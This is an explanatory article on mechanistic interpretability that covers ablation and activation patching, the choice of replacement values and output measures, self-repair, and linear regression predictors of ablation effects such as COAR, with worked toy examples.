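# Predicting the effects of ablation: trained models as automatic estimates of which network components matter

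## What an ablation effect is and why one would predict it

An ablation effect is the change in a trained neural network's output when a researcher disables part of the network. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small automatic corrections, so nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts do after training. One of its basic experiments is to disable a part and record how the output changes, much as a biologist knocks out a gene to learn its function. An ablation predictor is a second model that estimates the result of such an experiment without running it.

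### Components

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses simple units called neurons to process each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. The numbers a part outputs on a given input are its activations. Many image classifiers are instead convolutional networks, made mainly of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the image and respond to a local pattern such as a corner or a patch of fur.

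A component is any part of a network that a researcher can disable or replace separately, and researchers choose how finely to divide the network. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead divides the same model into roughly 32,000 edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later one. There are so many edges because the residual stream links every component to all the later ones, and because each head has three separate inputs. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still study it because people have already worked out several of its circuits by hand. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour.

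### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest form of ablation overwrites a component's output, or its weights, with zeros. Activation patching instead overwrites the component's activation with the one it had on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher then repeats the second run for the next component. Patching is more selective than zeroing because it changes only what differs between the two prompts. Zeroing a component would disturb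 the output if the component mattered for anything in the prompt, including the fact that the prompt is in English.

The procedure also applies to models that don't process text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a review from 2026, describes it for a sound classifier that recognises a vacuum cleaner. If patching in an activation from a run on that sound raises the "vacuum cleaner" score enough to change the prediction, the activation drives the model towards that class.

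After either operation, later parts of the network still receive an input from the component's place, and that input may be unlike anything they received in training. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) make this point about zeroing in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, lists such artificial disruption as a source of noisy results. An ablation effect therefore always depends on what the researcher put in the component's place.

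### The output measure and f(z, S)

An output measure turns the network's output into a single number. Networks that choose among alternatives produce a raw score, or logit, for each one. A common measure is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the incorrect classes. The margin is positive exactly when the network classifies the image correctly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure for the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. The measure is the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to the rest.

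Once the measure and the type of ablation are fixed, one function holds every answer that an ablation experiment could give. Write f(z, S) for the output measure on input z after ablating every component in the set S. The intact network gives f(z, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and the ablation effect of S is

f(z, S) − f(z, ∅).

If an image has a margin of 3 in the intact network and −1 after the ablation, the effect is −4, and the ablated network gets the image wrong. For activation patching, z stands for the pair of inputs. Researchers often write S as a mask, a list with a 1 for each component they keep and a 0 for each one they ablate. An ablation predictor takes a mask, and in some designs also the input, and estimates f(z, S) or the effect.

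### What exact measurement costs

Running the intervention measures the effect exactly. Each forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output, tests one set of components on one input. The counts below are for a single input. Those for the image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 come from Shah and colleagues. The count for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, comes from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which treats each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a component.

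| Network and components | Runs to test each one alone | Runs to test every pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention heads | 144 | 10,296 |
| ResNet-18, convolution filters | 2,306 | 2.7 million |
| ResNet-50, convolution filters | 22,720 | 258 million |
| GPT-2 small, edges | about 32,000 | about 512 million |
| Chinchilla 70B, neurons by position | 2.7 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Ablating the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes so little computation that no predictor is needed. The computation grows with finer components and with more inputs, and most studies average over many prompts. It grows fastest when components are ablated in combination, because N components have 2^N subsets. That is about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets for 144 heads, and a number with more than 9,600 digits for 32,000 edges.

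Search methods test only a small fraction of the subsets. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time and permanently removing it if the removal barely changes the result. On the year-completion behaviour it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Khadka ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small and counted between about 3,400 and 19,900 forward passes for each. The search starts from scratch for each behaviour, so the passes used on one do not help with the next.

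### Why separate effects do not add up

If the effect of a set were always the sum of its members' separate effects, N runs would settle all 2^N cases. A network with three parts is enough to show how this fails. Let A, B and C each be 1 when kept and 0 when ablated, and let the output be

4·(A or B) + C,

where "A or B" equals 1 if at least one of the two is present. A and B are redundant, and C contributes independently.

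| A | B | C | Output | Ablation effect | Sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 4. A researcher who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that only C matters, although A and B together account for four fifths of the output. The difference of −4 between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction between A and B. Because of this interaction, no weighted sum of A, B and C reproduces all eight outputs. A greedy search is also unreliable here, because it discards whichever of A and B it tests first and then has to keep the other.

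With "and" in place of "or", the sum of the separate effects is too large rather than too small. Removing A has an effect of 4, removing B has an effect of 4, and removing both also has an effect of 4, not 8. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and use ADDER gate for parts whose effects simply add, as C's does here. They sorted edges of GPT-2 small into the three types, then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a single edge of an OR gate had little effect on the output.

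Attention heads show the same pattern. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands something over, so the right next word is "John". Heads known as name movers copy that name to the output. Patching another head, L10H2, lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 while the name movers are intact, but by 0.31 once they are ablated. L10H2 partly stands in for the name movers, but testing heads one at a time would rank it as nearly irrelevant. Three other heads previously labelled backups showed no such change, so the label alone is a poor guide. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because the heads that remain after the circuit is ablated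 push towards the wrong name, so removing them as well partly restores the logit difference.

### Three kinds of predictor

Some predictors serve a single input or a single task. Shah and colleagues take one image, ablate random sets of components, and fit a simple formula that predicts the margin from the mask. They used 50,000 ablations for ResNet-18 and 200,000 for a larger image transformer. The formula gives predictions for untested sets, but only for that image. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses a similar predictor for a single task. Its small neural network takes a mask over the layers of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B and estimates how well the cut-down model performs.

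Another approach corrects an estimate that takes little computation, usually one from attribution patching. Attribution patching uses the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes, and assumes that this rate holds over the whole distance of the patch. According to Kramár and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass then give estimates for every component. The assumption often fails, and the estimates can be far off. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt the errors of many components share a sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and shift the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. With part of the computation reserved for checking the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by up to 26%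 compared with using the same amount of computation on checks alone.

An amortised predictor is trained once and can then be applied to new inputs, components or behaviours without refitting. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on recorded patching results to predict in words whether a given patch would change the target network's output, and to what. Tens of thousands of training examples were enough for some success on new questions. Khadka's system learns, across twelve behaviours, which edges to cut, but it still has to run GPT-2 small after every cut. He proposes replacing those runs with a learned model of each cut's effect, which could make it feasible to search the full set of 32,000 edges, but he has not built one.

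All three kinds learn from exact measurements, so prediction still requires some ablation runs. A predictor that takes 50,000 runs to fit saves nothing until it has replaced more than 50,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a correction learned on some prompts and reused on others will, within a few thousand prompts, save as much computation as it took to learn. For a researcher with one prompt and a dozen heads to compare, direct measurement is plainly better.

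### What a user needs to know

Anyone who uses a predictor of ablation effects has to ask whether it is faithful, whether it generalises, and whether they can trust it for their purpose.

A predictor is faithful if its outputs agree with exact measurements that were not used to fit it. (Papers on circuits use the word for how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything else is ablated.) Being fast does not make a predictor faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching, a fast approximation, with exact patching in networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of these networks, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.089, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

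Generalisation is how well a predictor does on ablations unlike those it was fitted to. The layer-mask network in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* explained 94% of the variance in performance on masks like its training masks, but did worse on masks that differed a lot from them. Measuring more ablations can help. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a synthetic network whose structure he knew and fitted a predictor to single ablations plus a growing number of pairs. As the number of measured pairs rose from 4 to 56, the predictor's average error on unmeasured ablations fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. It recovered redundant pairs like A and B well, but did not reliably recover components that work only in combination.

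How far to trust a prediction depends on the decision it informs, because users consult a predictor where they have no exact measurement. Kramár and colleagues use gradient estimates to shortlist components, measure the top-ranked ones exactly, then patch random subsets of the rest to bound how large an effect they could have missed. Zhang and colleagues warn that low error on individual effects does not carry over to ablating the parts of a circuit together. In the three-part network, a predictor that returns 0 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C matches every single-component measurement exactly. But an engineer who adds up these predictions and deletes both A and B to shrink the network will lose 4 of the 5 units of output when the predicted loss was zero.

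## Choosing the ablation, the output measure and the inputs

Before fitting an ablation predictor, a researcher must choose what replaces an ablated activation, which number to measure from the output, and which inputs to use. These choices define the label, the quantity that the predictor learns to output. Two accurate predictors for the same network can therefore disagree about which components matter if their labels are defined differently.

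### What to put in the component's place

Write A(x) for a component's activation on input x. The common options are:

- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation also uses A(x′), but x′ is a matched variant of x, as with the Louvre and the Colosseum.
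- Optimal ablation replaces it with whichever constant damages the output least.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its mean and its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head outputs the same large vector on every prompt, mean ablation will therefore have no effect, but zero ablation may have a huge one. The zero-ablation result is the relevant one for an engineer who plans to delete the head, but it is mostly a distraction for a researcher who wants to know how the network distinguishes one prompt from another.

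Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may make later layers process x as if it were some other input, or it may conflict with what the remaining components output and produce activations unlike any seen in training. To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant

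a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the intact network's output on a random input X, M(X; a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. There is no closed-form solution, so they start from the mean and improve a by gradient descent. No other replacement chosen without looking at the input can give a lower expected loss. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw among constants, and the average loss of several constants cannot be below that of the best one.

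They tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute the excess loss under the other methods to spoofing, so by their argument most of a zero-ablation label on this task is an artefact. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. For circuits of 1,000 edges, using optimal ablation on everything outside the circuit gave a loss 62% lower than using mean ablation and 32% lower than using counterfactual ablation.

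Optimal ablation is hard to use for training a predictor because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. Li and Janson call it intractable to optimise the constants for every candidate circuit. A predictor fitted to 50,000 random masks would need 50,000 optimisations. A researcher can instead fix one constant per component, but those constants will not be optimal for most masks.

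Either zero or mean ablation will probably do for finding a few heads with very large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between random samples of the data.

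The same ablation method can also have a different strength on each input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every replacement value on a scale set by a pair of matched prompts, one stating a truth and the other a falsehood. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two prompts' activations, and −1 replaces it with the other prompt's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, because zero is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation is. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, setting it to zero is a dose of −10. Mean and resample ablation have the same problem, because their doses also depend on the data.

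### What each output measure hides

The output measure also affects how hard the prediction problem is. Suppose a network chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 3, and two components each add 2 to that difference, independently of each other. The table gives the change in several measures from ablating one component or both.

| Output measure | Ablate one | Ablate both | Sum of separate effects |
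|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Probability of the right answer | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| Loss (negative log probability) | +0.26 | +1.26 | +0.53 |
| KL divergence from the intact output | +0.17 | +1.07 | +0.34 |
| Accuracy | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The components do not interact in the logit difference, but they appear to interact in every other measure. A predictor of accuracy would have to learn an interaction that comes entirely from the threshold between right and wrong answers.

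Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so shifts the logits by roughly a fixed amount. The logit difference misses any change that raises or lowers both answers' logits equally. It can also mislead when the network gives the wrong answer the higher logit, because a patch that only damages the network pulls the two logits together and looks like an improvement. The correct-class margin has the same faults, and its strongest wrong class can also change from one mask to the next, which puts a kink in the function that the predictor has to fit.

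Loss hardly changes while the network is confident, so it can't reveal components that contribute more than the network needs. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact network's predictions rather than the correct labels, so an ablation that fixes a mistake counts as damage. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, covers the whole output, but it rises with any departure from the intact output and so doesn't show whether an ablation helped or hurt. Accuracy misses every effect too small to change an answer, and it attributes a changed answer entirely to whichever component happens to push the output past the threshold.

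Measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and flagged those whose effect was two standard deviations from the average. They found both known negative name movers, heads that lower the right name's logit, when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability on the same prompts.

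### Self-repair

Later layers can partly make up for an ablated component, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts.

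For each layer they compared two effects on the logit of the intact model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of their input.

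The later layers caused the difference. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit. Late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributes 1 to the logit lowers it by only about 0.3.

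The compensation was fairly regular in this experiment. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They found much noisier compensation, which varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

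Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that the later components don't switch on in response to damage. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found neurons and other small units that already oppose the main truth signal in the intact network. When an ablation weakens that signal, the opposition weakens with it, which looks like repair. They describe the contribution of such a unit r at dose λ as

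E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant and a negative slope γ marks a unit that works against the signal. Of 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is encouraging for ablation predictors, since a slope is easier to learn than a switch. But the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, a range that zero ablation often overshoots.

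Other evidence suggests that more than one process is involved. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, by removing ten of them one by one from the small model Pythia-410M. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' increased contribution.

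Self-repair also limits what a predictor can learn from single ablations. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers of GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating them together with eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network, so a predictor trained only on those quantities could not distinguish them.

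To fix this, they measure each candidate head with and without the name movers in place, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact network alone. The choice of ablation may still affect which heads count as backups. Gong and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from another prompt and found three unresponsive backups among the same eight heads.

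### What activation patching estimates

Even with one component and one pair of inputs, activation patching can measure two different quantities. Let x be the clean input and x′ the corrupted one. Write Y(u, v) for the output measure when the network runs on input u but the component has its activation from input v. The researcher can patch the corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) or restore the clean activation in the corrupted run (denoising):

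NIE = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)  (noising)

PIE = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)  (denoising)

The abbreviations stand for natural and pure indirect effect and come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. The NIE is the ablation effect with its sign reversed. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an interaction term,

INT = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′),

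so NIE = PIE + INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the usual patching experiment, noising, always includes this term. It arises because the residual stream carries information about the input around the patched component, and later layers combine the two nonlinearly.

For example, suppose the component m and its bypass b are each 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If the output is 1 only when both are 1, then NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is 1, so denoising misses the component. If either being 1 is enough, then NIE is 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1, so noising misses it.

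For a smooth output measure, the interaction is

INT = δₘᵀ H δ_b,

where δₘ and δ_b are the changes in the component and the bypass between the two inputs, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output measure over the region between the runs. INT is therefore zero if either part stays the same or if the later layers act linearly in that region.

In GPT-2 small, INT can be nearly as large in magnitude as PIE. The name mover head L9H9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads (2.575), but its INT of −2.281 reduces its NIE to 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Ranking by PIE instead would miss the heads that detect the repeated name. Their PIE is near zero because the corrupted prompts in this experiment contain no repeated name.

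The two rankings agree when the inputs are similar. Their rank correlation was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.509 on the John and Mary task with all names replaced, and 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium. But very similar prompts can hide heads that matter. Swapping only the two names nearly eliminates the interaction, but it also nearly eliminates the effects of four heads in the known circuit.

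The result also matters for testing predictors. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformers, which researchers use as benchmarks because their structure is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction of this kind in 99 of 129 such models, so a predictor can do well on them without handling much of the difficulty of trained networks. Patching several components at once also introduces interactions among those components, which later sections treat as terms in a model.

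### Which inputs, and whether to average over them

Because patching changes only what differs between the two inputs, the choice of corrupted prompt determines which components can show an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads misses the components that represent that the answer is a country. The method of corruption also matters. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in MLP effects was two to five times higher when they added random noise to the subject's tokens than when they swapped in another subject. They suspect that the noise pushes the network outside its normal range.

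Most studies then average the effects over many inputs, which can make several mechanisms look like one. Suppose half the inputs depend entirely on head A and half on head B, and ablating the relevant head lowers the output by 4. Each head then has an average effect of −2, although its effect on any single input is either −4 or 0. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that both heads contribute to the output on every input.

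Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this happens in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found one circuit for addition and another for recalling which object is in which box. Neither circuit worked on the other task. They then ran the same method on an equal mixture of the two tasks. On a scale where 1 matches the full network, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. The new circuit consisted almost entirely of edges from the two separate circuits, so its high score did not show that the network had a single mechanism for both tasks.

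Circuits can also differ between prompts that a researcher would group under one task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on recalling that object and 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

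They propose grouping the inputs before averaging. Their method uses gradients to estimate every edge's effect on each input, keeps the edges that account for 99% of the total, and clusters inputs with similar patterns. It completely separated inputs from different tasks, and it largely separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. On the other pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Errors in the gradient estimates also carry over into the groups. A predictor that takes the input as well as the mask avoids the averaging but needs measurements on many inputs.

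The table lists the main options. The experimenter must also choose what fraction of components to ablate in each measurement, and this choice matters most for linear predictors.

| Choice | What speaks for it |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Matches what happens when an engineer deletes the component |
| Mean ablation | Keeps the component's constant output, so the effect reflects what varies between inputs |
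| Resample ablation | Uses activations the component really produces, though it takes several draws to reduce noise |
| Counterfactual ablation | Isolates one chosen difference between inputs |
| Optimal ablation | Gives later layers the least false information |
| Logit difference or margin | Keeps the sign of the effect and is closest to additive |
| Loss | Tracks the right answer without requiring a choice of wrong answer |
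| KL divergence | Covers the whole output |
| Accuracy | Is often what the user finally cares about |
| One label per input | Keeps different mechanisms apart |
| Average over similar inputs | Reduces noise and needs fewer predictors |

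## Fitting a linear predictor to random ablations

The simplest ablation predictor is a weighted sum with one coefficient per component. Its prediction for a mask is a constant plus the coefficients of the components that the mask keeps. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats such linear approximations as one family of methods, alongside those that modify specific components and those that use gradients.

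To find the coefficients for one input, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Choose an ablation, an output measure and an ablation fraction, which is the share of components that each mask removes.
2. Draw a random mask (m₁, …, m_N), with 1 for kept and 0 for ablated.
3. Run the ablated network on the input and record the output y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually several times per component.
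5. Find the constant b and the coefficients c₁, …, c_N that minimise the sum of the squared differences between y and b + c₁m₁ + … + c_N m_N.
6. Draw new masks, run the network on them, and compare the outputs with the formula's predictions.

The coefficient cᵢ estimates how much component i adds to the output, averaged over random ablations of the other components. If the masks ablate components independently, then as the number of masks grows, cᵢ approaches the average output over masks that keep i minus the average output over masks that ablate it.

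### The procedure on the three-part network

The network with output 4·(A or B) + C has only eight masks, so its regression can be worked out exactly. If each part has an even chance of removal, all eight masks are equally likely, and the best fit is

prediction = 1 + 2A + 2B + C.

Single ablations gave A and B an effect of zero, but the regression gives each a coefficient of 2. A adds 4 to the output in the half of the masks where B is ablated and nothing in the other half, so its average effect is 2, and the same holds for B. The regression's predictions are 1 too high when A and B are both present or both absent, and 1 too low when only one is present. The outputs have a variance of 3.25 and the errors a variance of 1, so R², the share of the variance that the regression explains, is 1 − 1/3.25, or about 0.69.

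If each part instead has a 10% chance of removal, the best fit is

prediction = 3.24 + 0.4A + 0.4B + C.

| A | B | C | Output | Prediction, 50% removed | Prediction, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.64 |
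| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.24 |

The network is the same, but A's coefficient has fallen from 2 to 0.4. A matters only when B is missing, and B is now missing from one mask in ten instead of one in two. In general, A's coefficient is 4α at an ablation fraction of α, so it approaches the single-ablation result of zero as α shrinks. C's coefficient is always 1, so A ranks below C when α is below 25% and above C when α is higher. With "and" in place of "or", A's coefficient would be 4(1 − α), which rises as α shrinks.

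The 10% formula has a smaller typical error than the 50% formula, because most of its masks leave the network nearly intact. But its error is largest, at 3.24, when A and B are both missing, which is the case an engineer who plans to delete both parts would need it to predict. Only one mask in a hundred removes both, so these errors have little effect on the fit.

### COAR

Shah and colleagues applied this procedure to large networks in 2024 and called it COAR (component attribution via regression). They ablated components by setting their weights to zero. They ran their three main tests on image classifiers, using the correct-class margin as the output measure. An appendix adds tests on two language models.

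| Network | Task | Components | Masks per input | Share ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% |
| ViT-B/16, an image transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 200,000 | 5% |
| GPT-2 | Predicting the next token in short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 2.5% |
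| Phi-2, a Microsoft language model | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 2.5% |

To test the formulas, they drew new masks and computed, for each image, the correlation between predicted and measured margins. On ResNet-50, COAR's average correlation was 0.65 for masks that removed 5% of the filters. The best of four alternatives, which ablated each filter alone and added up the separate effects, reached 0.34. The other three used gradients. COAR also beat all four on the other two classifiers. Adding up separate effects predicts poorly here because a 5% mask removes 1,136 filters at once, which leaves a network very unlike the intact one in which each filter was tested.

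More runs explain at most part of COAR's advantage. On ResNet-50, COAR still beat the separate effects with a fifth of its masks, or 20,000 runs, which is fewer than the 22,720 needed to ablate each filter once. On ResNet-18, cutting the masks to a fifth lowered the correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65.

The linear formulas predicted the effects of ablation better for GPT-2 than for Phi-2. On GPT-2 the average correlation over 1,000 stories was 0.89 for masks that removed 1% of the components, 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%. On Phi-2 it was 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58 over 500 questions. The correlation for ResNet-18 also fell as more components were removed, from 0.74 at the 10% used for fitting to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Shah and colleagues think this decline may mean that a linear formula is too simple, and suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods.

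A correlation of 0.65 means that the formula explains only about 42% of the variance, even after the best possible rescaling. Correlation also ignores the overall level and scale of the predictions, and COAR's masks do little to determine the level. Every mask for a given network removes the same number of components, so one could raise all the coefficients by the same amount and lower the constant to match without changing any prediction at that size. The correlations show that COAR ranks ablations of similar size fairly well, but not that it can predict how far the margin will fall. Masks of varying sizes would determine the level better.

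### Editing a network with the coefficients

Shah and colleagues also used the coefficients to decide which components to delete in order to change a network's behaviour. Their method, COAR-Edit, takes a few target inputs on which the behaviour should change and some reference inputs on which it should not. For each component it computes

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the component's coefficient over the n inputs in the target set T or the reference set R. This is the statistic of an ordinary t-test for a difference between two averages. A strongly negative τ marks a component that lowers the margin on the target inputs compared with the reference inputs. To raise the margin on the targets, the method ablates the components with the most negative τ. To lower it, the method ablates those with the most positive.

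One test of COAR-Edit used a ResNet-18 trained on images in which half of the aeroplanes had a small blue square in the corner. The network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes, and adding it to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. COAR-Edit used ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters to ablate. Ablating them raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 1%.

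Another test used a ResNet-50 trained to classify whether people in photographs had blond hair. Blond men were rare in its training data, and it classified only 47% of them correctly, although its overall accuracy was 96%. Ablating 26 of the 22,720 filters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 85% and lowered overall accuracy by 5%. In a third test, ablating eight filters in a ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy on the chain-link fence class from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy held steady.

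The researchers measured the accuracy of each edited network directly, so the evidence that the edits worked doesn't depend on the predictions being accurate. The edits also show that the coefficients can be useful well outside the range they were fitted on, since 26 filters is about 0.1% of a ResNet-50 and the masks in the main ResNet-50 experiment removed 5%. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the coefficients with further training would allow finer changes, and they don't recommend ablation as the best way to edit a network.

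### How much to ablate

COAR's coefficients depend on the ablation fraction in practice, as they do in the three-part example. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of ResNet-50 formulas on masks that removed 5% of the filters and another on masks that removed 10%. The 5% formulas were better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and the 10% formulas were better for large ones. It therefore makes sense to fit on masks about as large as the ablations whose effects one wants to predict.

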